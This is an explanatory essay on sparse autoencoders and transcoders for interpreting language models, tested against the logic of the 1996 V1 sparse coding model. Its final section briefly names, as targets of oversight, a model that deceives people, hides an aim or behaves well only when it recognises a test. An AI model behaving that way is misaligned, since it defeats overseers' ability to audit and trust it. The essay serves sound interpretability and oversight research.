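Researchers also use sparse coding to study AI, by fitting sparse dictionaries to the internal activity of language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It processes each token through a series of layers, and the token's state after each layer is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers hope that a dictionary can break these lists down into parts that people understand. The equations are close to those of the 1996 model, but the data are different, and a good fit has a different meaning.

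### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

An artificial neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and passes the total through a simple function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. Researchers can look for the texts that activate a neuron most to find out what it represents, much as physiologists look for a cell's best stimulus. This often fails in language models because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

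The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic explored in small networks in 2022. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the hypothesis is that a network's activity encodes many more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the patterns add up when several features are present. In an image-processing network described in *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), the activity for a picture of an elephant plus the activity for a picture of a pink ball came close to the activity for a picture of both.

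Two neurons whose activity can be positive or negative can represent three features in superposition, for example as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the activity is (1, 0). Multiplying this by each pattern, number by number, and adding up the products gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so setting negative values to zero recovers the features exactly. When the first two features are present together, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear half as strong as they are. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at a time. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, since the first neuron's activity changes with all three features.

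Sparse coding assumes this situation, with more elements than dimensions and few elements active at once. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that if 100 out of a million possible features are active at a time, sparse inference needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, whereas a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions, which would be enough for sparse inference but not for a linear readout.

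The superposition hypothesis remains unproven for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are no more features than neurons, and that sparse dictionaries can yield interpretable elements even without superposition. Finding such elements is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

Researchers had already applied sparse coding to language by 2012, when, according to Klindt and colleagues, a team led by Murphy replaced standard word representations with sparse ones, and precision in a test of how well people could interpret the representations rose from 46% to 92%. Soon after Anthropic's work on superposition, the company Conjecture reported that a very simple network could recover known features from artificial data. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt,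 2024) describes how the method then spread from small language models in 2023 to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024. The version for GPT-4 had 16 million units.

### The sparse autoencoder

The simple network is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Let h be the list of numbers that describes the activity at one place in the language model for one token. An encoder turns h into a list of latents z, and a decoder turns the latents into a reconstruction ĥ:

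z = ReLU(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dz + d

The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary elements, and the latents play the part of the coefficients. Each row of the matrix E is a filter that determines one latent. The lists e and d contain constants that shift the results. Training adjusts E, e, D and d together to lower the loss

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

averaged over many tokens. As in sparse coding, this combines the squared error with an absolute-value penalty, except that latents cannot be negative. Researchers usually fix the length of the dictionary elements, for the same reason that Olshausen and Field controlled it in 1996. In a later version, the JumpReLU autoencoder, each latent has its own threshold. Another, the TopK autoencoder, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token.

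O'Neill and Klindt trained an autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model that represents each token with 768 numbers. The autoencoder had 16,896 latents, or 22 per dimension, which is close to Olshausen's estimate for cat V1. After training on 406 million tokens, about 40 latents were active for an average token. The squared reconstruction error was 6% of the error from always guessing the average activity. But 71% of the latents had not fired during the last 50,000 training steps, so the dictionary in use was much smaller than 16,896 latents.

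Training doesn't label the latents, so researchers collect the texts that activate each one most and look for what they have in common, often using another language model. O'Neill and Klindt gave GPT-4 the ten examples that activated a latent most strongly, and the tokens that its dictionary element makes the language model most and least likely to predict, and asked for an explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict which of ten new examples activated the latent (five did). If its guesses are accurate, the label describes well when the latent is active, but this doesn't show whether the language model uses the property that the label names.

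### A fit without an independent comparison

The 1996 model learned its dictionary from photographs, without using data from V1 cells, so the dictionary could have failed to match the cells. An SAE learns its dictionary from the activity of the network that researchers want to understand. The network's neurons serve as the input, as the pixels did in 1996, but there is no counterpart to the V1 cells against which to check the dictionary.

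| | 1996 model | SAE for GPT-2 Small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Patches of photographs | Activity of one layer |
| Numbers per example | 256 | 768 |
| Dictionary elements | 192 | 16,896 |
| Training examples | About 400,000 patches | 406 million tokens |
| How it finds the coefficients | Repeated adjustment | A single pass |
| Independent comparison | Receptive fields in V1 | None |

Good reconstruction shows that a sparse dictionary can describe a network's activity, but it does not confirm a prediction about the network, because the dictionary was trained to reconstruct that activity. Testing the SAE on new text guards against overfitting, but the activity still comes from the same network. Following the logic of the 1996 experiment would require learning a dictionary from text alone and then checking whether the language model's activity patterns resemble it.

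Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a closer counterpart to the SAE in neuroscience, a sparse autoencoder for recordings from real neurons. It separated the responses of dopamine neurons into one component for the value of a stimulus and another for its salience, or how much it stands out. They ask whether such components are the "ground truth", and the same question applies to SAE latents in AI models.

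Researchers can check a method's results on artificial data because they know which features the data contain. Conjecture generated data with twice as many features as dimensions, and its autoencoder recovered them almost completely as long as the sparsity penalty was within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten. Like Olshausen and Field's artificial images, these data largely fitted the method's assumptions. When Conjecture applied the method to a small language model, the results looked so different from those on the artificial data that it planned further experiments to check whether the features were real.

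Another check is to replace the language model's activity with the reconstruction and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. If they hardly change, the reconstruction keeps most of what later layers use. This tests the reconstruction as a whole, so an SAE with entirely different latents would pass equally well if its reconstructions were as good.

In the V1 model, each coefficient stands for a neuron's firing, but an SAE's coefficients, called latents, don't correspond to single parts of the language model. Researchers can use an SAE without assuming that the language model itself performs sparse inference. They use the encoder to detect features in the language model, so when it computes a latent badly, they may conclude that a feature is present when it is not.

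### One pass instead of competition

An SAE encoder computes each latent in one pass, usually from a single weighted sum of the activity. The latents don't send signals to each other, so they don't compete as they do in sparse inference. Researchers call this amortised inference because the encoder learns during training to produce codes directly, rather than searching for the best code for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding.

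The encoder's filters can differ from the dictionary elements, so training can partly compensate for the missing competition. In the earlier two-pixel dictionary, a filter with weights 0 and 1.21 would give the third latent the right value for all three inputs in the table: 1.21 for (1, 1), 0.73 for (1.4, 0.6) and 0 for (1, 0). But for (0.6, 1.4), the mirror image of the second input, it would give 1.69 when the right value is 0.73.

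O'Neill and Klindt prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose that eight numbers carry 16 features, that at most three are active at once, and that ideal sparse inference could recover them. When only feature 1 is present, the weighted sum for latent 1 must equal the feature's strength, and the sums for the other latents must be zero or less, so that ReLU outputs zero for them. The same applies to feature 2, so it contributes zero or less to the sum for latent 1. When both features are present, their contributions add, and latent 1 must keep its correct value, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero. The same argument for every pair shows that each latent's filter would have to ignore the other 15 features. That requires 16 independent filters, but only eight are possible on eight numbers.

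The proof rules out perfect recovery but doesn't show how large the error is. The more general theorem by Vafaii and colleagues covers most types of SAE in use, including JumpReLU. TopK autoencoders are an exception, because whether a latent stays active depends on all the others. This competition is cruder than explaining away, because it depends on which latents are largest, not on how much their dictionary elements overlap.

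On artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, O'Neill and Klindt found that the coefficients from iterative sparse coding correlated with the true ones over 10% better than the SAE's latents did. For GPT-2, they tried an encoder with an extra layer of neurons, which reduced the error from 6.2% to 5.1% with about the same number of active latents. GPT-4 could explain both encoders' latents about equally well.

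A more accurate encoder isn't necessarily better for understanding a language model. Researchers had preferred simple encoders partly because a powerful one might extract features that the model never uses. O'Neill and Klindt consider this concern overly cautious, since the model's activity is itself the product of many rounds of complex processing. That is a good reason to expect complex activity, but it doesn't mean that later layers can read out everything a powerful encoder can.

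The dictionary may be a bigger problem than the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data that left out certain combinations of features, then tested them on those combinations. When iterative inference used the true dictionary, a simple classifier was right in about 97% of cases. But replacing an SAE's encoder with iterative inference while keeping its dictionary barely improved the results, because many dictionary elements pointed in the wrong directions. More training data did not close the gap either. Using iterative inference while learning the dictionary worked well with up to about 500 features, but with thousands it also produced poor dictionaries.

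The differences are smaller on real language models. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on eight sets of texts. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with iterative codes, 94.6% with TopK latents and 95.6% with the model's raw activity.

Vafaii and colleagues, a team that includes Olshausen, changed both the inference and the learning in their method, BeFOND. Latents with overlapping elements suppress one another, and the learning rule compensates for rare features offering fewer chances to learn. With 524,288 latents for Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using a single latent were right 78.9% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of text. In a test of changing one property in the model's activity without changing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and the best of those SAEs scored 0.748. Another iterative method did worse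 than the one-pass SAEs on both tests, scoring 75.1% and 0.685. Iterative inference can evidently help, but only when combined with a good way of learning the dictionary.

### What AI researchers can record and change

Physiologists' recordings miss many of V1's neurons, but a researcher with full access to a language model can record every neuron for every token. The researcher also knows every weight, so the connections between neurons don't have to be inferred.

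Interventions on a language model are also exact. Researchers can set one neuron, or a pattern across thousands, to any value and rerun the same text with everything else unchanged. Comparing runs with and without the change shows its effect on every other neuron at once, with practically no noise, whereas Chettih and Harvey had too few trials to measure any single pair of neurons reliably. The best test of explaining away in V1 would be to silence chosen neurons and see which others take over. In an artificial network, that experiment needs only a few lines of code.

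These advantages solve the problems of noise and missing data, but not underdetermination. Someone who knows every weight can test any explanation of how the model works but still has to think of one, like someone with a complete parts list for the cash register. The advantages also depend on access to the weights, so outside researchers can study open models such as Gemma this way, but not a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

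### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activity at one place in the model. It leaves open how a layer turns the activity it receives into the activity it passes on. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this by training a similar network to imitate part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which processes each token separately:

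z = ReLU(Ex + e)

ŷ = Dz + d

L = |y − ŷ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here x is the MLP's input and y is its actual output. The network differs from the SAE only in that it predicts the output instead of rebuilding the input. Each latent then amounts to a rule for what the layer does: if the input matches this filter, add this pattern to the output.

Such rules make it possible to connect latents in different layers. At a given token, latent i in an earlier layer directly adds

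zᵢ (Dᵢ · Eⱼ)

to the weighted sum for latent j in a later layer. Dᵢ is the pattern that the earlier latent adds, Eⱼ is the later latent's filter, and the dot stands for multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. If this product is 0.5 and the earlier latent has a value of 4, it adds 2. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The product in brackets comes from the weights alone, so it describes a connection that holds for every text. With SAEs, by contrast, the path between two latents runs through the MLP's own neurons, and the effect of one latent on the other can differ from text to text.

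Researchers can also use the weights to infer a latent's label. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in GPT-2's vocabulary would directly activate one latent in the first layer. The top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent probably responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones. In a blind comparison on another model, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents, so describing computation better did not make the latents harder to interpret. Transcoders have since become much larger, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses some with 163,840 latents per layer.

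Chris Olah of Anthropic describes the change from SAEs to transcoders as a move from modelling representation to modelling computation. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), he warns that this change makes a new kind of error possible. An SAE with understandable latents and accurate reconstructions is at least a valid description of what the activity contains. A transcoder, however, can predict a layer's output accurately while using a different mechanism from the layer's own, which may give different results on unfamiliar inputs.

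Olah's example is a layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. A transcoder can imitate it with two latents for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values, and it learned this solution from random inputs. Olah then made one list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra latent that responded to this list and produced the matching output, although the layer processes this list like any other. The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because one active latent replaces three. The extra latent works like the look-up table in the cash register example, but it was introduced by the transcoder and isn't part of the layer's mechanism.

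A transcoder replaces one layer at a time, and its output has to match the real layer's output at every step, which limits how far its computation can differ from the model's. In the example, Olah removed the false latent by training the transcoder to match how the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly.

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom than per-layer ones because their latents contribute to the outputs of several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small logical network with a known mechanism. They could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties could favour the replacement. There is preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour in real language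 models.

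## Whether the dictionary finds the model's own features

Treating a latent as one of the language model's own features relies on versions of the first two premises about V1. Resemblance becomes the claim that the latents match features the model represents. Exclusivity becomes the claim that the same latents would not have appeared if the model had represented something else, or nothing. Researchers have no counterpart to the V1 cells to compare an SAE's latents with, so they mostly check Resemblance indirectly. They change something unrelated to the language model, such as the dictionary's size or random starting weights, and see whether the latents stay the same. To check Exclusivity, they fit dictionaries to untrained networks.

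### Why a sparse dictionary might succeed

Klindt and colleagues make the optimistic case in three steps. They suppose that a list z of underlying variables generates the data. Each entry stands for something that may or may not be present, such as an elephant, and most entries are zero at any time. A function g turns the list into an image or a text, and a network f turns that into activity. Both functions are highly nonlinear. But Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, a network trained to classify its inputs ends up with activity that depends linearly on the variables:

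f(g(z)) = Φz

Each column of the matrix Φ is the pattern of activity for one variable, and the patterns add together. The superposition hypothesis assumes this addition, whereas the theorem derives it from training.

The second step uses compressed sensing, a theory of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. If at most K of N variables are active, K log(N/K) dimensions are enough to recover them, up to a constant factor. This formula gives the 920 dimensions that Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimated. Compressed sensing assumes that the patterns in Φ are known, whereas sparse coding has to learn them from the activity. This is possible in principle when the conditions of the uniqueness theorems hold.

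The third step is to check the result. Nobody knows the true variables, so Klindt and colleagues propose using interpretability as a substitute for comparing the result with them. They assume that a true variable is easier to interpret than a mixture, just as a unit that responds to elephants is easier to interpret than one that responds to both elephants and balls.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the first two steps. The theorem assumes as many variables as dimensions, but compressed sensing is needed only when there are more variables than dimensions. The theorem also requires a network that has reached the best possible solution on data with a particular clustered structure. Some variables, such as the pose of an object, may need a curved surface instead of a single direction. A plain sum also cannot represent which properties belong together, because "blue triangle and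 red square" has the same four parts as "blue square and red triangle".

Klindt and colleagues suggest that poor inference might be why SAEs often disagree with one another. On this view, the features exist and a better inference method would find them. Alternatively, the activity may have no unique set of features to find.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a test with artificial data that helps to separate these two possibilities. They generated activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so the data did determine the features. Three other popular types recovered almost none. One of them, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance in the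 activity but matched only three of the 3,200 features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about three per million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. These results support Klindt and colleagues' suspicion that the methods are at fault, at least when the data fit the theory. They also show that a dictionary can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing most of the features. This matters for real models, where reconstruction is one of the few things researchers can measure.

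### Dictionaries of different sizes

If a language model has a definite list of features, a large enough dictionary should contain them all, and enlarging it further should change little. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this on eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

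Two SAEs were compared by inserting latents from the larger one into the smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added something the smaller SAE lacked. Latents that made it worse duplicated something the smaller SAE already covered. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two dictionary elements point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, separates these two kinds of latent fairly well. Latents whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction.

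By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE had no counterpart in the smallest. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE made noticeably larger errors on text containing it. This is the less worrying finding, because nobody would expect 768 latents to cover everything in GPT-2.

The latents that did have counterparts are a bigger problem for the idea of a definite list. Some were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE. Others resembled several smaller latents at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and would need two to describe a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine, one for each combination, and would need only one. The sparsity penalty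 favours the second solution even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

The two-pixel dictionary behaves the same way. If light in the first pixel stands for "blue" and light in the second for "square", the description of the input (1, 1) with the lowest total penalty uses only the combined element. The penalties depend only on the input and the dictionary, so they would be the same whether or not the network had any use for the combination.

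To find out whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary elements of the first. It described 49,152 elements with 2,304 units, using about four for each element. The element for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system included a unit for Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

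The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary elements, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may be missing from these parts. It is also a sparse dictionary whose size researchers chose, so there is no more reason to treat its units as the model's own features than the latents they describe. A combined feature can also be one of the model's own. For example, a network that has to remember which colour goes with which shape needs more than a sum of separate colour and shape features, and a "blue square" feature would meet that need. The results show that neither finding a combined latent nor dividing it into sensible parts settles how the model represents the combination. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

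### Different starting points

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, using an algorithm that maximized the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder filters and matching by dictionary elements gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. For a larger SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The proportion of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained.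 With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one were still missing from the other eight.

The unshared latents were harder to explain on average than the shared ones, but some had clear explanations that predicted their activity well, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trained a single SAE would therefore miss interpretable latents that another seed would have found. Larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds, though one would expect them to agree more if they were converging on a complete list. Longer training improved the agreement.

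In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each latent has a close match in another run. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of runs. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching criterion is looser. It excludes the encoder and allows several latents to share one match. The model and dictionary size also differ.

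Gerasimov and colleagues found that automatic explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings, or pieces of words, in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents. They also switched off latents from each group to measure the effect. Because unstable latents are active less often (for 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), they switched off four times as many of them. This still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones. So most of what an SAE contributes to predicting ordinary text does not depend on the seed. An average over ordinary text can hide the importance of a rare latent, though, and the artificial data suggest that SAEs are worst at finding rare features.

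Gerasimov and colleagues also found that although each unstable latent rarely reappeared, together these latents occupied much the same region of the activity space in every run. If the activity contains a flat plane, for example, two SAEs may both describe the plane well but use different directions within it. In an artificial example, 80 features pointed in all directions of a 32-dimensional space and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

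This explains how a dictionary can be unstable when the thing it describes is stable, but it is less clear how much of the instability in GPT-2 arises this way. The unstable latents occupy a region whose effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space. That is far more than the two dimensions of a plane, and two regions of that size would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way. More training does not eliminate the instability, since about 8% of the latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

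The older SAE with ReLU and an absolute-value penalty had almost no unstable latents, but its reconstruction was worse. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs and kept the most reproducible, which gave a stable dictionary that reconstructed about as well as usual. But agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run has the same training objective. If the sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" latent, that latent will appear in every run.

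### Networks that have learned nothing

The simplest skeptical reading of the 1996 result is that it shows only what photographs are like. An SAE's latents could likewise reflect the text a language model processes rather than anything the model has learned. One test is to train an SAE on a network with random weights, which processes the same text through the same architecture but has no learned features. Any latents found in it must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE.

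Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on several randomised versions. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise with the original weights' mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each token. They scored automatic explanations of 100 latents per SAE.

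For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smallest models, the trained version did better, consistent with an earlier Anthropic result for one-layer networks.

A short calculation shows why a random network might have interpretable latents. Suppose that the input is already a sparse sum of patterns, so that x = Dz. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

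Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the patterns from D to WD but leaves the coefficients z the same, so a latent that responded to the word "Tuesday" in the input can still do so. Hillar and Sommer describe the same result in an experiment with randomly mixed pixels. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with such steps may make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the Pythia results.

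The latents of trained and randomised models differed in a way the scores did not reflect, and Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. In trained models, latents responded to a progressively wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected of abstract features, whereas in randomised models they tended to respond to only one or a few tokens throughout. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" is very easy to explain, so it scores well even if the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also mention work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its sparse units, words, already carry meaning.

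Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and measured how stable the latents were across seeds. SAEs for the trained model had a large group of stable latents. SAEs for the random model had almost none, even though many of their latents still had good explanations. This is the best evidence here for Exclusivity, because it identifies something a trained network has and an untrained one lacks. It also complicates the idea that a random network merely passes on the structure of text, because SAEs trained with different seeds should have recovered that structure if it had survived intact.

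Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, the dictionary elements stayed fixed at their random starting values. In another, they could change, but their cosine similarity to those values had to stay at or above 0.8.

The second version scored close to a fully trained SAE on every measure. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE, and scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. Another test measured whether one fact about a subject could be changed without changing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while keeping the language its people speak. The second version scored 0.73 on this test, and the trained SAE scored 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

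These elements are only partly random, however. An element with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any direction that training might move it toward. That is a very close match in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where the best of 73,728 random elements would typically reach only about 0.1. When the elements could not move at all, the variance explained fell to 58% and the editing score to about 0.6. Both measures are therefore sensitive to learning, though they do not distinguish well between a rough dictionary and a precise one.

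Another measure did not distinguish even entirely random elements from trained ones. When researchers picked the single latent that best indicated a property, such as the topic of a news story, its accuracy was 70% in both cases. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will fit by luck. The measures may also rank SAEs differently. For image models, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the standard measures correlated neither with one another nor with a score based on automatic explanations.

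### What each type of autoencoder presupposes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that some disagreement between SAEs is inevitable, because each type of SAE can isolate only features with a certain geometry. The comparisons so far treat such disagreement as a kind of error. *Projecting Assumptions* defines a latent's receptive field, a term borrowed from neuroscience, as the set of all activity patterns that make the latent active.

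With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can isolate a feature only if a flat boundary separates that feature from everything else. It can't isolate a feature that corresponds to values between 1 and 2 along some direction if smaller and larger values mean other things. Any flat boundary that includes the medium values also includes either the smaller or the larger ones.

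In a TopK autoencoder, latents compete, so their receptive fields can have more complicated shapes and the SAE can separate features that differ in angle. But the SAE uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits features that all need the same number of dimensions. A language model's features may need different numbers of dimensions, for example if it represents truth along a single direction and the days of the week in a plane.

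Hindupur and colleagues report that SAEs miss features that break their assumptions, in both artificial data and real activity. Their new type of SAE, SpaDE, allows for both curved boundaries and features of different dimensions, and it found some features that the others had missed. But to choose the right SAE, researchers need to know how the model arranges its features, which is a large part of what they wanted to learn from the SAE.

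Curved arrangements are common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, days of the week lie around a loop and colours form a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl. The curves affect the model's output, since moving the activity gradually from the point for Wednesday to the point for Thursday smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers.

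An SAE could capture such a curve with a few latents that are always active together and whose values give the position on it. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found that none did this. Instead, the latents acted as local detectors, each covering a stretch of the curve, and several redundant latents often covered the same stretch. For calendar years, some latents responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years. The curve was still present in the combined activity of the latents, but inspecting them one at a time would not reveal it.

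Bhalla and colleagues compare these latents to neurons in the brain that each respond to a limited range of a stimulus. They also think curves explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because a curve can be divided into stretches in many equally good ways.

### A clock that turns

A hypothetical network shows what this way of describing a curve can hide. The network stores the time on a twelve-hour clock as an angle θ, in two neurons with activity (cos θ, sin θ). As the time changes, the activity moves around a circle. A later layer adds three hours to any time by applying the same rule, a 90-degree rotation that takes the activity (x, y) to (−y, x).

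Now fit an SAE to the two neurons. Suppose that it has twelve dictionary elements, spaced 30 degrees apart, and uses one at a time. The nearest element is never more than 15 degrees away. If δ is the angle to that element, the best coefficient is cos δ, and the reconstruction explains a share cos²δ of the activity's squared length. Averaged over all times, the share is

½ + sin(2a)/(4a), with a = 15° = π/12

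which comes to 97.7%. With 24 elements it would be 99.4%. The latents would also be very easy to explain: one responds around three o'clock, another around four, and so on. None of the explanations mentions turning.

A dictionary with four elements, which point along the positive and negative directions of the two neurons, fits the network's rule better and reconstructs the activity perfectly. But it usually needs two active latents, and its absolute-value penalty averages 1.27, compared with 0.99 for the twelve-element dictionary. Unless λ is small, the twelve-element dictionary therefore does better on the training objective.

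The twelve latents would do well on most of the tests above. If another seed produced the same elements rotated by 15 degrees, the reconstruction would be equally good, and each element would have a similarity of 0.97 to its nearest counterpart. The dictionary would count as perfectly stable by the usual threshold of 0.7, although the positions of its elements are arbitrary. An intervention would also work, since replacing the "twelve o'clock" element with the "three o'clock" one would make the network answer six instead of three.

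Describing the network in terms of these latents would produce a lookup table with twelve entries, in which twelve becomes three, one becomes four, and so on. The table gives the right answers for whole hours, but it fails when the network adds 20 minutes, a turn of 10 degrees. Adding 20 minutes three times takes the network from twelve o'clock to one. The table rounds 20 past twelve back to twelve, so it stays at twelve however many times the step is repeated.

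The example supports a more general argument that activity alone does not reveal computation. A second network could store the time in the same way but use only the first neuron, to tell one half of the clock face from the other. An SAE receives only the activity, which is identical in both networks, so it would produce the same dictionary for both. Improving the sparse inference, training data or dictionary size could not change this, because the networks differ in the weights that come after the activity.

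One reply is to use a transcoder, which is trained on the layer's output as well as its input and so would certainly distinguish the two networks. It might still learn the table, since twelve rules like "if the hand is around twelve, output three" need only one active latent at a time. The correction Olah used for his absolute-value example would help, which is to train the transcoder to match how the output responds to small changes in the input. When the clock hand moves slightly away from the centre of a latent's range, the real output moves with it, but the twelve-rule transcoder's output hardly changes. The correction would therefore favour the four-element solution, whose weights do show a quarter turn.

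A second reply is that activity gives good clues even if it doesn't settle the matter. A network that didn't use the order of the hours would be unlikely to arrange them in a circle. Bhalla and colleagues developed a method to recover such arrangements from a trained SAE by looking for groups of latents that are active together more or less often than chance would explain. The twelve clock latents are never active at the same time, so the method should group them, and a plot of the group's reconstructions would show the circle. In Llama, the method recovered known curves, such as the one for temperature, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues regard it as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct. A circle also only suggests a rotation, which researchers would have to confirm in the later layers.

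A defender of SAEs can also accept the argument and make a weaker claim. The twelve latents do show that the network tracks the time, and roughly what time it is at each moment. For some purposes, that is enough. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activity, not as the list of features the model truly uses.

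## Whether dictionaries reveal the computations that matter for oversight

A dictionary that shows roughly what time a network's clock is tracking may be good enough for many purposes, but overseers of AI models often need more, so the two remaining premises, Realisation and Use, matter to them. Oversight doesn't require a language model to carry out sparse inference, so for AI, Realisation becomes the claim that the model takes the steps researchers infer from a dictionary. Use becomes the claim that later layers rely on what a latent stands for. Both claims should be easier to test in a language model than in V1, because researchers can intervene on the model exactly.

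### What overseers need to find out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests AI models before release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before people use it, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents. In all three, overseers would look inside a model mainly to learn whether it deceives people or hides an aim, whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test, and whether their search has missed anything.

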